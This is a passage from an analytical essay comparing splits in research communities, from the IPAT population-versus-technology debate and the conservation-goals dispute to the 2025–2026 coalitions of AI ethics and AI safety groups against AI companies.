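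The third method takes the increases of 34%, 11% and 405% as shares of their total, 450%. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a logarithmic method also produces shares that add up to 100%. Commoner's published results for six pollutants match the logarithmic method. In those results, population accounts for 12% to 20% of the blame and technology for 40% to 90%, less than the 95% in his talks.

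Technology is the largest factor in the growth of fertiliser use whichever method one uses, but this isn't true of everything people consume. Ehrlich and Holdren chose total energy use, which rose by 140% between 1940 and 1969 while the population rose by 53%. They divided 53 by 140 and attributed 38% of the increase to population. By the same calculation, population accounts for only 5% of the increase in fertiliser use, so in this case the choice of product affected the result more than the choice of method.

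Resources for the Future's *A Disposable Feast* used electricity instead, and attributed 90% of the growth in electricity use to higher consumption per person and 10% to population. Ehrlich and Holdren had warned against using electricity this way, because much of its growth came from replacing other fuels.

The line between affluence and technology is also uncertain. The distance Americans drove per person doubled between 1946 and 1967, which counts as greater affluence in the formula. Commoner thought this was partly a mistake, since many people had to drive further after moving to suburbs without adequate railways.

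### Why the formula did not settle the quarrel

Both sides could use the formula because it fits any explanation of why the factors changed. Commoner asked what had changed since 1946. Ehrlich and Holdren also asked what determined the total damage, and pointed out that population and affluence would matter even if neither was growing. Suppose a country of 200 million people starts using a dirtier fertiliser while its population stays the same. Technology accounts for the whole increase in damage, but a country with half as many people would have done half the damage.

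*A Brief History of "IPAT"* (Holdren 2018, written in 1993) rejects the idea that everybody had been right. Holdren argued that if one side says only technology matters and the other says population, affluence and technology all do, the first side is wrong. The logic is sound, but Commoner's 1972 article did give population and affluence some influence, though much less than technology. Ehrlich had also been more one-sided in public than in *Science*. *The Closing Circle* quotes him as saying that cars, pesticides and carbon dioxide "can be traced easily to too many people". Each side found the other's popular claims easier to attack than its technical ones.

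Other critics objected to the formula itself. Paul Stern of the National Academy of Sciences wrote in 1993 that the debate was "futile" because nobody could assess the factors independently. Holdren replied that he and Ehrlich had stressed the connections between the factors from the beginning. From the left, Science for the People's *Ecology for the People* accused both Ehrlich and Commoner of neglecting "the tools of radical social analysis". An average for the whole population does hide who consumes most and who chooses the technology. Commoner had noticed that the dirtier industries tended to be more profitable than those they replaced, and asked whether this was a coincidence. The formula has no term for profit, so it cannot be used to answer his question.

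According to *Time*, most scientists blamed a combination of population and technology. A federal commission that had heard from Ehrlich and Holdren also took a middle position. Its final report, *Population and the American Future* (1972), called population growth "one of the major factors" in environmental deterioration.

Governments could act before the dispute was settled. The United States banned most uses of the pesticide DDT in 1972 and later phased lead out of petrol. Both sides could support such measures, since Ehrlich and Holdren had also called for "the redirection of technology". As Commoner would have expected, lead pollution fell steeply even though the population and the distance people drove kept growing. Carbon dioxide has been harder to control. In 2022 the IPCC reported that growth in population and in income per person had been the strongest drivers of fossil fuel emissions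 over the previous decade.

*The IPAT Equation and Its Variants* (Chertow, 2000) describes how the formula's use changed over 30 years. People first used it to find the most damaging factor. Later, many environmentalists used it to ask how far better technology could offset growth in population and affluence. The two sides therefore shared a tool and some remedies, but Holdren mentions no joint project between them in his history. Action on pollution also didn't help Ehrlich's campaign for smaller families, which lost influence during the 1970s.

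### Nature for its own sake or for people

The later dispute was about the goals of conservation. In 1985 the biologist Michael Soulé set out principles for the new field of conservation biology, including that the diversity of life is valuable in itself. In *What Is Conservation Science?*, Kareiva and Marvier (2012) proposed revised principles for a world that people dominate. Peter Kareiva was chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, one of the world's largest conservation organisations, and Michelle Marvier was an ecologist at Santa Clara University.

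Issues in Science and Technology's *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science* traces Kareiva's doubts partly to his testimony in a Seattle courtroom for protecting the spotted owl's forests. Loggers sat at the back with their children and held placards that read, "You care more about owls than my children." Kareiva and Marvier later urged conservationists to protect habitats where people live and work, and to look for projects with companies that combined development with concern for nature. In a related essay they wrote that conservation should enhance the natural systems that "benefit the widest number of people", which is close to what Gifford Pinchot had wanted a century earlier.

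Soulé replied in a 2013 editorial that this "new conservation" was an economic or humanitarian movement that "does not deserve to be labeled conservation". Miller, Soulé and Terborgh (2013), in *The “New Conservation’s” Surrender to Development*, accused its supporters of treating nature as a warehouse for people and of assuming that it recovers easily from damage. Doak and three colleagues (2013), in *What is the future of conservation?*, objected that the new conservation changed the goals of conservation as well as its methods, and had little scientific support.

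In *Shared Conservation Goals But Differing Views on How to Most Effectively Achieve Results*, Kareiva and Marvier (2013) answered that they had mainly described how the field had developed, not prescribed what it should become. But they had offered new principles, and in a related essay they stated what conservation "should" seek.

Some of the dispute was about facts, such as how well damaged forests recover or whether people protect more wildlife as they become richer. Better evidence could narrow those disagreements, but it could not settle whether to protect a rare snail that is of no use to anyone. Soulé would protect the snail for its own sake, while someone who valued only human benefit would have no reason to. In many places this difference in values has no practical effect, because a forest that shelters rare species may also keep a city's water clean.

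### A call for peace

In November 2014, Tallis (2014) and the marine biologist Jane Lubchenco published an appeal in *Nature* with 238 co-signatories, women and men from around the world. They wrote that a healthy debate had turned into "vitriolic, personal battles" that discouraged funders and slowed progress, and that a few people, nearly all of them men, dominated the debate.

Tallis and Lubchenco proposed that conservationists accept every reason for protecting nature and choose the one that suits the audience. An organisation might talk to a water company about clean rivers and to a church about the worth of living things. They also wanted fewer philosophical debates and more tests of which projects work. They cited as a precedent the main international treaty on biodiversity, which covers conservation, sustainable use and the fair sharing of benefits.

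The appeal was not entirely neutral. Heather Tallis was lead scientist at The Nature Conservancy, where Kareiva also worked, and Lubchenco was on its board, according to a news item about the appeal, *A call for inclusive conservation*. Accepting all reasons for conservation also suits people who want to use economic arguments better than it suits those who think such arguments devalue nature. Tallis and Lubchenco called this worry valid but still recommended economic arguments wherever they would win more support. Signing the appeal did not commit anyone to give money or work together, so it was not cooperation in the strict sense.

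### What 9,264 conservationists thought

The appeal did not show what most conservationists believed. Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues investigated this in *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided* (2019), using an online survey that ran from March 2017 to May 2018. After removing duplicates and incomplete answers, they had responses from 9,264 people in 149 countries. Respondents rated their agreement with 38 statements on a seven-point scale. The statements covered the issues in the new conservation debate, such as whether conservationists should protect nature for its own sake and whether people may be moved to make room for parks.

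Sandbrook and colleagues then looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer in related ways. They divided the responses at random into three equal parts, searched for patterns in two of them and checked the result on the third. They found three dimensions of opinion.

| Dimension | What it covers | Respondents against |
|---|---|---|
| People-centred conservation | The role of local people and others whom conservation affects | 5.4% |
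| Science-led ecocentrism | Using science to protect species and ecosystems | 2.3% |
| Conservation through capitalism | Companies, markets and economic language | 28.1% |

Sandbrook and colleagues tested 126 statistical models of the survey answers, with up to nine clusters, and found no evidence of separate groups. If the field had been split into two camps, supporters of new conservation would have scored high on people and capitalism and low on ecocentrism, and traditional conservationists would have done the opposite. Most respondents favoured both people-centred conservation and science-led ecocentrism, which the debate's leading figures had often treated as competing approaches.

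Respondents still disagreed about practical matters. According to figures from the University of Cambridge, 57% thought strict protected areas were necessary, and 49% thought it wrong to displace people for them. Only 52% said conservationists should work with capitalism, though 84% believed companies could be a positive force. On the older dispute over whether to blame population or affluence, 77% wanted slower human population growth and 88% wanted to reduce the environmental impact of the rich, so most respondents supported both aims.

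The survey probably makes the field look more united than it is. Respondents could favour both wildlife and farmers without having to say which should come first when a park boundary runs through a village. Sandbrook and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that even moderate differences can lead to different priorities. They also relied on people sharing the survey online, so their sample over-represented highly educated people from rich and English-speaking countries. Because the survey began more than two years after the appeal in *Nature*, it cannot show how divided the field was when the quarrel started.

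### Practice without agreement

Governments have since combined the two approaches. In December 2022 the members of the biodiversity treaty agreed to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030, though many traditional conservationists had wanted 50%. The same agreement encourages large companies to disclose their effects on nature and promotes payments to people who look after ecosystems. Supporters of either definition could find something they wanted in it without accepting the other side's reasons.

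The disagreement can return when officials choose which land to protect. In the same issue of *Nature* as the 2014 appeal, the conservation scientist Bob Pressey cited an estimate that only 7% of Costa Rica's protected forests would have disappeared without protection. A government can therefore meet a target by protecting land that nobody wanted to clear, and avoid the places where wildlife and people compete.

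### Leaders and members

In conservation, the leading voices seem to have been more divided than the membership. Soulé thought Kareiva's programme did not count as conservation, while most respondents to a survey a few years later saw no need to choose between people and wildlife. The evidence from the 1970s is weaker because nobody ran a comparable survey, and it consists mainly of Time's remark about most scientists. Co-authorship studies, like those of AI researchers, could not have settled the question either, since people can agree without working together.

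Leaders' opinions still matter disproportionately because leaders decide what organisations do. Doak and colleagues thought new conservation had caused fundamental changes at the world's largest conservation groups by 2013. In the later survey, senior conservationists were more favourable to conservation through capitalism than junior ones. They may have changed their minds once they had to raise money, or organisations may have promoted people who already held that opinion.

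## What predicted cooperation, capture or irrelevance

Five things may predict what happens after a research community splits: a patron that wants decisions it can administer, a measurable target, a common opponent, people who belong to both sides, and independent income. Agreement on aims evidently does not decide the outcome. Tobacco researchers all want fewer people to die from smoking and can count how many smokers quit, yet they remain bitterly divided over e-cigarettes. Conservationists never settled why nature matters, but governments still put both sides' ideas into one treaty.

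The table compares eleven splits. A common opponent here means someone whose plans both sides wanted to stop, so a virus does not count. A side had its own base if it had members, jobs or money that its rival's patron could not take away.

| Split | Who paid | Did a government need an answer? | Common opponent | Shared method or measure | Own base | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potter and Georgetown | A family foundation, for Georgetown | Yes, on research with people | None | None | Georgetown only | Potter's definition became irrelevant within bioethics |
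| Theologians and bioethicists | Churches; federal commissions | Yes, on genetic research | None | None | Both | Theologians lost influence on policy |
| Bush's council and other bioethicists | Federal government; universities | No, Bush had already set his stem cell policy | None | None | Both | The council had official standing until 2009 |
| Comprehensive and selective health care | Aid donors, mostly for selective care | Yes, on how to spend aid | None | Deaths, in part | Mainly selective care | Selective care dominated, then some programmes combined the two |
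| Social and risk-factor epidemiology | Research funders | Seldom | None | Death rates | Both | Both continue within one field |
| E-cigarettes | Tobacco companies; Bloomberg | Yes, on sales | Tobacco companies, until they sold e-cigarettes too | Quitting rates | Both | The split continues |
| The covid declarations | A free-market institute hosted one side | Yes, urgently | None | Deaths, in part | Both | One side gained office after an election |
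| Pinchot and Muir | Government; clubs and railways | Yes, on public forests | Loggers and miners, at first | None | Both | They cooperated, fought, and ended with separate agencies |
| Environmental justice and large organisations | Members and foundations, mostly for the large organisations | In part | Polluters, in local disputes | None | Unequal | Some joint campaigns; federal gains lost in 2025 |
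| Ehrlich and Commoner | Universities and book buyers | Yes, on pollution | None | The same formula | Both | No joint project, but some shared remedies |
| New and traditional conservation | Conservation organisations | Yes, on treaty targets | None | Protected land, in part | Both | A treaty combined parts of both programmes |

### Who gained influence

The best predictor of a group's influence is whether it has a patron with decisions to make. Research agencies needed rules for experiments on people, and Georgetown's bioethicists, unlike Potter, could supply them. Patrons' preference for usable answers also favoured bioethicists over theologians and vaccination over village councils. It helped Pinchot too, because he offered Congress an office that could run the forests.

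Bush's council and the covid declarations do not fit this pattern. Bush gave official standing to people who debated ends and wrote few rules, and the Great Barrington Declaration gained official influence because a sympathetic candidate won an election. In both cases a president promoted people he already agreed with. Practical usefulness may matter most when political leaders have no strong opinion.

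This predictor also risks circular reasoning, because any definition that wins can look easy to administer afterwards. Documents from before the outcome are better evidence, such as the National Institutes of Health's 1975 complaint that the Hastings Center had not produced guidelines.

A measurable target helped vaccination campaigns and social epidemiologists, but it was a less reliable predictor. Farr's death counts did not change the Poor Law, and campaigners won a national agency to protect scenery, which nobody could measure. Measurement did even less for cooperation. Ehrlich and Commoner kept quarrelling even though they used the same equation.

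Independent income helped communities survive, though survival didn't guarantee influence. Churches kept employing theologians after federal commissions had stopped responding to their arguments. The Sierra Club continued after losing the fight over Hetch Hetchy, while Potter never got the centre he wanted.

Having members does not always protect an organisation from its largest donor. In the early twentieth century, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) moved its main effort from fighting racial violence to education. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) links the change to the NAACP's biggest funder, the Garland Fund, and calls this "movement capture". Such evidence is stronger than a list of donations because it compares an organisation's agenda before and after the money came.

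In the other cases, the bodies that came closest to capture were those that a patron had created or whose members it chose, such as company ethics boards, Philip Morris International's foundation and Bush's council. Researchers elsewhere in those fields had other employers and funders. The second Trump administration has had a wider effect because so many American medical researchers depend on one agency.

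### Who cooperated

Four of the eleven pairs did some joint work. Muir and Pinchot both campaigned for forest reserves, and environmental justice groups and large organisations fought an incinerator together. Polio campaigns delivered other health services, and social epidemiologists contributed to a standard textbook. Only the two environmental pairs had a common opponent. All four had a limited task that people could finish without settling the main dispute. This is partly true by definition, because cooperation requires a task.

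Personal ties had mixed effects. Michael Fischer, who ran the Sierra Club, already agreed with much of what its critics said and helped them from inside. But Muir and Pinchot, who had camped and fished together, still fought over a valley that each wanted for a different purpose. The World Health Organization warned governments against Derek Yach's tobacco-funded foundation even though he had once worked for the organization.

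Sociologists have studied many more alliances than these. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviews research on when separate organisations pool resources to pursue a shared goal, which is close to the strict meaning of cooperation. It identifies five factors that help coalitions form: social ties, suitable organisational structures, compatible beliefs and identities, political conditions, and resources.

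They strongly emphasise "bridge builders", people with ties to more than one organisation. For example, past collaborations and the connections of five activists explained which groups joined Win Without War, a coalition against the American invasion of Iraq. But when day care workers went on strike in Berlin, feminist organisations did not join them, and nobody in those organisations had the connections to make the strikers' case.

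Threats also bring people together. In Cleveland, attempts to close abortion clinics united chapters of the National Organization for Women that had been divided by class. This unity can end when the threat does. An American antiwar coalition dissolved after Democrats won the White House, because many members had seen Republican leaders as the source of the problem.

The evidence on shared beliefs is less consistent. A 2010 analysis that combined earlier studies found that compatible ideologies were sometimes enough to produce a coalition. But the sociologist Jeffrey Haydu described a late nineteenth-century campaign against impure food whose members joined for quite different reasons. Farmers feared big eastern businesses, temperance campaigners thought bad food led to drinking, and a consumers' league wanted women to protect their households. Haydu argues that this variety made the coalition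 broader. The campaign is a real example of what Stix and Maas proposed for AI, where people agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it.

Van Dyke and Amos reconcile these findings by looking at how closely the partners work together. A casual alliance can tolerate more disagreement than one whose members meet often and plan joint events. Close partners also have to bargain, and Public Welfare Foundation (2025) cites research in which coalition members offered better terms to people who shared their beliefs.

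Poor organisations have a reason to pool their resources, but joint work takes staff time, so coalitions are more common when resources are plentiful. A large difference in wealth can also lead the poorer group to change what it asks for, as people who fear absorption expect. The Ogoni people of Nigeria wanted indigenous rights and autonomy, but they emphasised environmental damage instead to win support from organisations such as Greenpeace, and they gained powerful allies by doing so.

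Researchers know much more about how coalitions form than about whether they succeed. Van Dyke and Amos found some evidence, including from labour campaigns in Latin America, that broad coalitions do better, but they describe research on the question as limited.

### Why organisations split

Splitting seems to hurt a cause. In the best-known study, which Fuller (2005) describes in *What Works?*, the sociologist William Gamson randomly selected 53 American protest groups from hundreds active between 1800 and 1945. About 49% won most or all of the advantages they sought, and groups that split were less likely to succeed.

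But a group may also split because it is already failing. Kretschmer, in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* (2025), gives the example of British anti-nuclear campaigners, who had disagreed from the beginning but did so much more visibly when the movement declined. She also finds splits after victories, when members have to choose a new goal, and when a movement is growing, because a breakaway group can easily find supporters.

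Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, avoided some of this difficulty by studying denominations over a century, including the years when they held together. They found that splits were related to earlier structural changes, such as mergers, and to a denomination's size. The resources available to denominations had no effect.

One of their historical examples shows how an attempt at control can turn a disagreement into a split. Northern and southern Methodists had disagreed about slavery since 1784 and had lived with a compromise since 1816. In 1844 the church's national conference tried to remove a bishop who had become a slaveholder, and the southerners left to form their own church. The disagreement was 60 years old by then, so it cannot explain why the church split when it did.

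The finding on resources seems to contradict Kretschmer's remark about boom times. This may be because a church split mostly redistributes existing congregations, while a new protest group can recruit people who did not belong to any group before. AI research communities may be more like the protest groups, since a breakaway institute can hire new graduates.

A movement can also gain from variety. Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, studied 292 national black organisations active between 1955 and 1988. They measured diversity as the chance that two organisations picked at random differ in their goal or tactic:

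diversity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is the share of organisations in one category. If the organisations divide equally among four tactics, diversity is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. If 90% use one tactic and 10% use another, it is 0.18.

Olzak and Ryo found that more diverse goals led to more protests, while more diverse tactics made the desired policy changes more likely. The number of protests also affected diversity, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a divided movement would always do better as a single organisation.

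### When a radical rival helps

One community may also help another without cooperating with it. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its "radical flank", and have long argued over whether it makes moderates look reasonable or discredits the whole movement.

Haines, in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, argued that black radicals had helped moderates more than they had hurt them. He compared the outside income of seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Moderate organisations' income generally rose from 1957. After 1965, income generally fell for SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical organisations. Fuller reports that contributions to the NAACP, which had once seemed radical, increased tenfold over several years after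 more confrontational groups appeared.

*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of the book, pointed out that 46% of the income figures were estimates or missing. Haines also left the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims out of the income comparison, although they were important to his argument. Funders may also have had other reasons for their choices. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation's largest civil rights grants of the late 1960s went to the National Urban League and the NAACP, and Ford preferred established organisations working in education and law. Fear of radicals could have strengthened this preference, but a cautious foundation might have had it anyway.

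Experiments can isolate the effect better. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports one with 1,116 people on animal rights and another with 1,656 on climate change. Each participant read about two groups. The researchers varied whether the first group had radical or moderate demands and radical or moderate tactics. In the animal rights experiment, for example, it either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and poured animals' blood on meat trucks. The description of the second group, which was moderate, never changed.

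| Experiment | Support for the moderate group when the other used moderate tactics | When the other used radical tactics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 | +0.24 |
| Climate (100-point scale) | 69.31 | 73.15 | +3.84 |

Both differences are statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. The radicals lost more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group using them by 0.95 points, about four times the moderates' gain.

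Radical demands, as opposed to radical tactics, had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. Communities that disagree about what the problem is differ mainly in their agendas, so a researcher who makes an alarming claim in a journal may not increase support for a more cautious colleague.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that reading about both groups in quick succession probably made the contrast stronger. Their study also had nobody trying to link the two groups, as opponents of a real movement would. *They're going too far*, which reports an experiment with 1,407 Austrians, suggests that this omission matters, because moderate climate activists gained from a radical flank only when they actively distanced themselves from it.

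Results outside these experiments vary. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* describes a survey of 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil's week-long campaign to block a motorway. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose, though other events that week could have contributed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports different results from two experiments. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* summarises a 2025 review in which radical flanks helped moderates in many studies and harmed them in others. Harm was more likely when the radicals used violence.

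Extreme protests can also reduce support for the wider cause. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found in six experiments that extreme protests reduced support for the movement behind them, and in five of those experiments they also reduced support for its central cause. Simpson and colleagues found no such loss, perhaps because their participants also read about a moderate group they could support instead.

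Moderates can gain influence by attacking their allies. Kretschmer describes a campaign to put women's equality into the Texas constitution, in which self-described moderates presented other feminists as dangerous radicals and won over conservative legislators who had resisted them. This tactic helped pass a law, but it was not a form of cooperation. The researchers who studied the campaign thought the tactic suited hostile political settings and should not be an activist's first choice.

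### How little eleven cases can prove

Eleven cases are too few to separate five predictors. If each predictor is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, at least 21 of which never appear. A good fit could also be a coincidence. A worthless predictor with a 50% chance of matching each outcome would match at least nine of the eleven about 3% of the time. With five such predictors, the chance that at least one would do so is about 15%. The predictors here were also chosen after the outcomes were known, which makes a good fit even weaker evidence.

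The cases are not independent of one another. Donald Trump's victory in 2024 gave one side of the covid dispute control of research money, and it led to the end of the federal order on environmental justice and to budget cuts for single-disease health programmes. Because these outcomes all followed from one election, they are not three separate pieces of evidence that politics matters. Most of the cases are also American, and several depend on decisions made in Washington during the 1970s.

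The eleven cases are also famous, which distorts the sample. Historians write about long quarrels with memorable leaders, and a disagreement that two research groups settled quickly leaves little to study. The cases therefore probably make splits look more lasting and more bitter than they usually are. Larger studies have this problem too. Simpson and colleagues quote Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock, two scholars of protest movements, who wrote that research on radical flanks "tends to reflect biases of case selection and context".

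The outcome of a case also depends on when one stops counting. Environmental justice campaigners wrote their letters in 1990, and the result looks different at each of these dates:

| Last year counted | Apparent outcome |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Promises from the large organisations, but no federal order |
| 1995 | Influence, through President Clinton's executive order |
| 2019 | Influence and cooperation, after national organisations signed a joint climate platform |
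| 2025 | Loss of federal standing, with some state laws still in force |

Van Dyke and Amos mention a similar case, a network of labour and environmental groups in Wisconsin that lasted ten years and then collapsed as union support declined. It would count as a lasting coalition in a study that ended in its ninth year and as a failure in one that ended in its eleventh. Checking every case after the same number of years would make the comparison fairer, but it could still miss later results. For example, in 1907, ten years after Congress set rules for managing the forest reserves, Pinchot had an agency, but Muir's allies had none until Congress created the National Park Service nine years later.

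## What the predictors say about AI in 2026

The two sides had a common opponent in three of the eleven historical splits, and they did some joint work in two of those three. They also did some joint work in two of the eight splits without a common opponent. A gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 28% of the time, so a common opponent is only a weak reason to expect cooperation. Since 2025, AI ethics and AI safety have had a common opponent in the companies and officials who want as few binding rules for AI as possible.

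### Campaigns against the same companies

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years, a form of what lawyers call pre-emption. The ban threatened Colorado's law against discrimination by AI and the laws on catastrophic risk that California and New York were considering. More than 100 organisations, including civil rights groups and university centres, asked House leaders to drop it. Groups that worry about advanced AI, such as Encode (formerly Encode Justice), also lobbied against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

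The researchers' allies can take only part of the credit, because state attorneys general and Republican governors also opposed the ban. The two communities could also lobby for the same vote without committing anything to each other. In December 2025 President Trump renewed the threat to state AI laws by ordering the Justice Department to challenge them in court. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three such laws have since called the agent break-ins of 2026 "a warning shot to us all".

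The Future of Life Institute tried to build a more lasting alliance. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark invited about 90 people to a New Orleans hotel in January 2026 without telling them who else would be there. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to trade unionists and progressive organisers. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who works at the institute, called this "a very deliberate design choice", since companies' size and money usually let them dominate such meetings. By contrast, the backers of the institute's Asilomar principles in 2017 included Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

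The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. One would ban developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe. Others deal with harms that have already happened. Companies would have to test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts before releasing them, and could not use AI as "a liability shield". Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, adds that the institute was spending up to $8 million on a related advertising campaign in five states.

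People at the meeting agreed easily on principles this general. Nguyen reports that 94% of them supported even the least popular one. But one endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that the provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration" before they could become policy.

A permanent organisation followed on 15 September, when Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 members. Its website lists five organisations on the steering committee, including the Future of Life Institute, the Montreal research institute Mila and the Omidyar Network. Omidyar also belongs to Humanity AI, a group of foundations that mostly supports AI ethics. A funder of ethics work and a leading safety organisation therefore now help run the same coalition, which is closer to cooperation than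 anything in 2023.

Other campaigners moved towards the safety side's concerns without joining it. On 14 September, Fight for the Future, a digital rights group best known for opposing surveillance, published the statement *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The group's director, Evan Greer, distrusted the executives who had just asked for a slowdown but believed them about the danger. She asked Congress for strict regulation of past and future harm "without undermining open source models or entrenching the largest players". Her condition about open source models could bring the group into conflict with safety researchers who want to stop companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models.

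On 29 September more than 60 civil society organisations and experts went further (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). They describe their work as covering digital rights, labour, racial justice and several similar causes, but do not list technical AI safety. In the text reproduced in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), they want governments to "impose an immediate global moratorium on the development, financing and sale" of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The moratorium would last until five conditions were met, including independent certification before release and a ban on systems that could improve themselves beyond human control.

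In 2023 groups like these had different priorities. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* records that campaigners at the British AI Safety Summit wanted leaders to prioritise "well established harms". In October 2025 some safety researchers were asking for less than a moratorium, which rights campaigners demanded within a year. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and prominent safety advocate, as saying that the signatories of that month's statement did not want "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

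Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco on 12 November. They want the court to ban the companies from building or releasing new AI models, and they accuse the companies of following an "unlawful path to disaster". Their case relies on California's unfair competition law, and they allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems.

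The plaintiffs also say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. This resembles the causal part of the distraction claim, except that they blame the companies rather than the people who warn about extinction.

Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Alliance is concerned with advanced AI, while Public Citizen is a consumer group and the Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online. All but the Irreplaceable Education Fund had endorsed the declaration, which fits the finding that past ties help coalitions form. The lawsuit meets the strict test of cooperation because it takes staff time and money, but the partners are campaign groups, not the two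 research communities.

### Who signed and who stayed away

About 900 people and 300 organisations had endorsed the declaration by December, though some appear on the list more than once. The signatories include non-researchers, such as a school bus driver and a seventh-grader, so the total is a poor guide to what researchers think.

The names include safety researchers such as Russell, David Krueger, Malo Bourgon and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI. There are fewer from the ethics side. The best known is Meredith Whittaker, who helped found the AI Now Institute and has criticised talk of existential risk. Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Emily Bender and Kate Crawford are absent, as are DAIR, AI Now and Data & Society. The organisers have not said whom they approached, so these people may have declined or may not have been invited.

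The text may be one reason for their absence, since none of its 33 principles mentions discrimination, racial bias or damage to the environment. Leaving these subjects out probably made it easier for Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, to endorse the same document as the American Federation of Teachers. It also supports the fear that uniting means being absorbed, because the problem that Buolamwini and Gebru measured in 2018 is missing from the broadest joint statement so far. The Ogoni likewise gained allies by putting their original demand second.

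MAP-AI's open letter of 2 October, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* (2026), came from outside this alliance. Its 80 endorsers, including academics and civil society organisations, welcomed the new alarm about AI but insisted that it should "reinforce, rather than displace" concern about harms that others had documented for years. They named biased outputs, the exploitation of data workers and the environmental damage from data centres.

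The letter's endorsers also preferred several connected initiatives to "a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator", whereas the moratorium's supporters had demanded a binding international agreement three days earlier. Part of the difference is procedural, because the endorsers feared that haste would shut the public out and invite "inappropriate government action". The Global Network Initiative, one of the two organisations behind the letter, has technology companies among its members. This could explain some of the caution, but human rights lawyers often distrust emergency powers anyway.

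Campaigners in poorer countries sometimes define the problem in a third way. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) describes a July statement by two networks with 71 member organisations between them. Their main complaint is that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" control the technology. Someone who holds this view might oppose a safe AI system as firmly as an unsafe one if the same companies owned both.

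| Initiative | From AI safety | From AI ethics | Other partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Many researchers; the Future of Life Institute's money and staff | A few individuals | Unions, churches, parents' groups, politicians |
| Pro-Human AI Coalition | Future of Life Institute | Omidyar Network, as a funder | Project Liberty, think tanks |
| Moratorium call | No stated role | Campaigners on related subjects | Labour and environmental groups |
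| Lawsuit | A campaign group | None | Consumer and child-safety groups |
| October letter | No stated role | Academics and campaigners on related subjects | Human rights organisations |

Safety organisations had already made an international demand of their own in the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), which asked governments to agree on what AI must never do. The first names on its *Individual Signatories* list are mostly people from safety organisations. But Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, also joined the call and later supported the moratorium. According to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check 'Unprecedented Dangers'*, the aim was to have the agreement working by the end of 2026. In September 2026 the moratorium's supporters were still asking governments to begin negotiating.

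AI companies may not remain a common opponent for ethics and safety researchers. The Future of Life Institute has made enemies among the companies, and Dawn reports "fierce criticism from major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House". But AFP's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) describes a call by company heads in September for a coordinated slowdown, which many safety researchers also want. Tobacco companies similarly stopped being a common opponent when they began to sell the e-cigarettes that some of their old critics favoured. If AI companies win a slowdown on their own terms, some safety researchers may welcome it while Greer and Gebru oppose it.

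### What governments want to know

Governments have asked for narrower expertise since 2025. That February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

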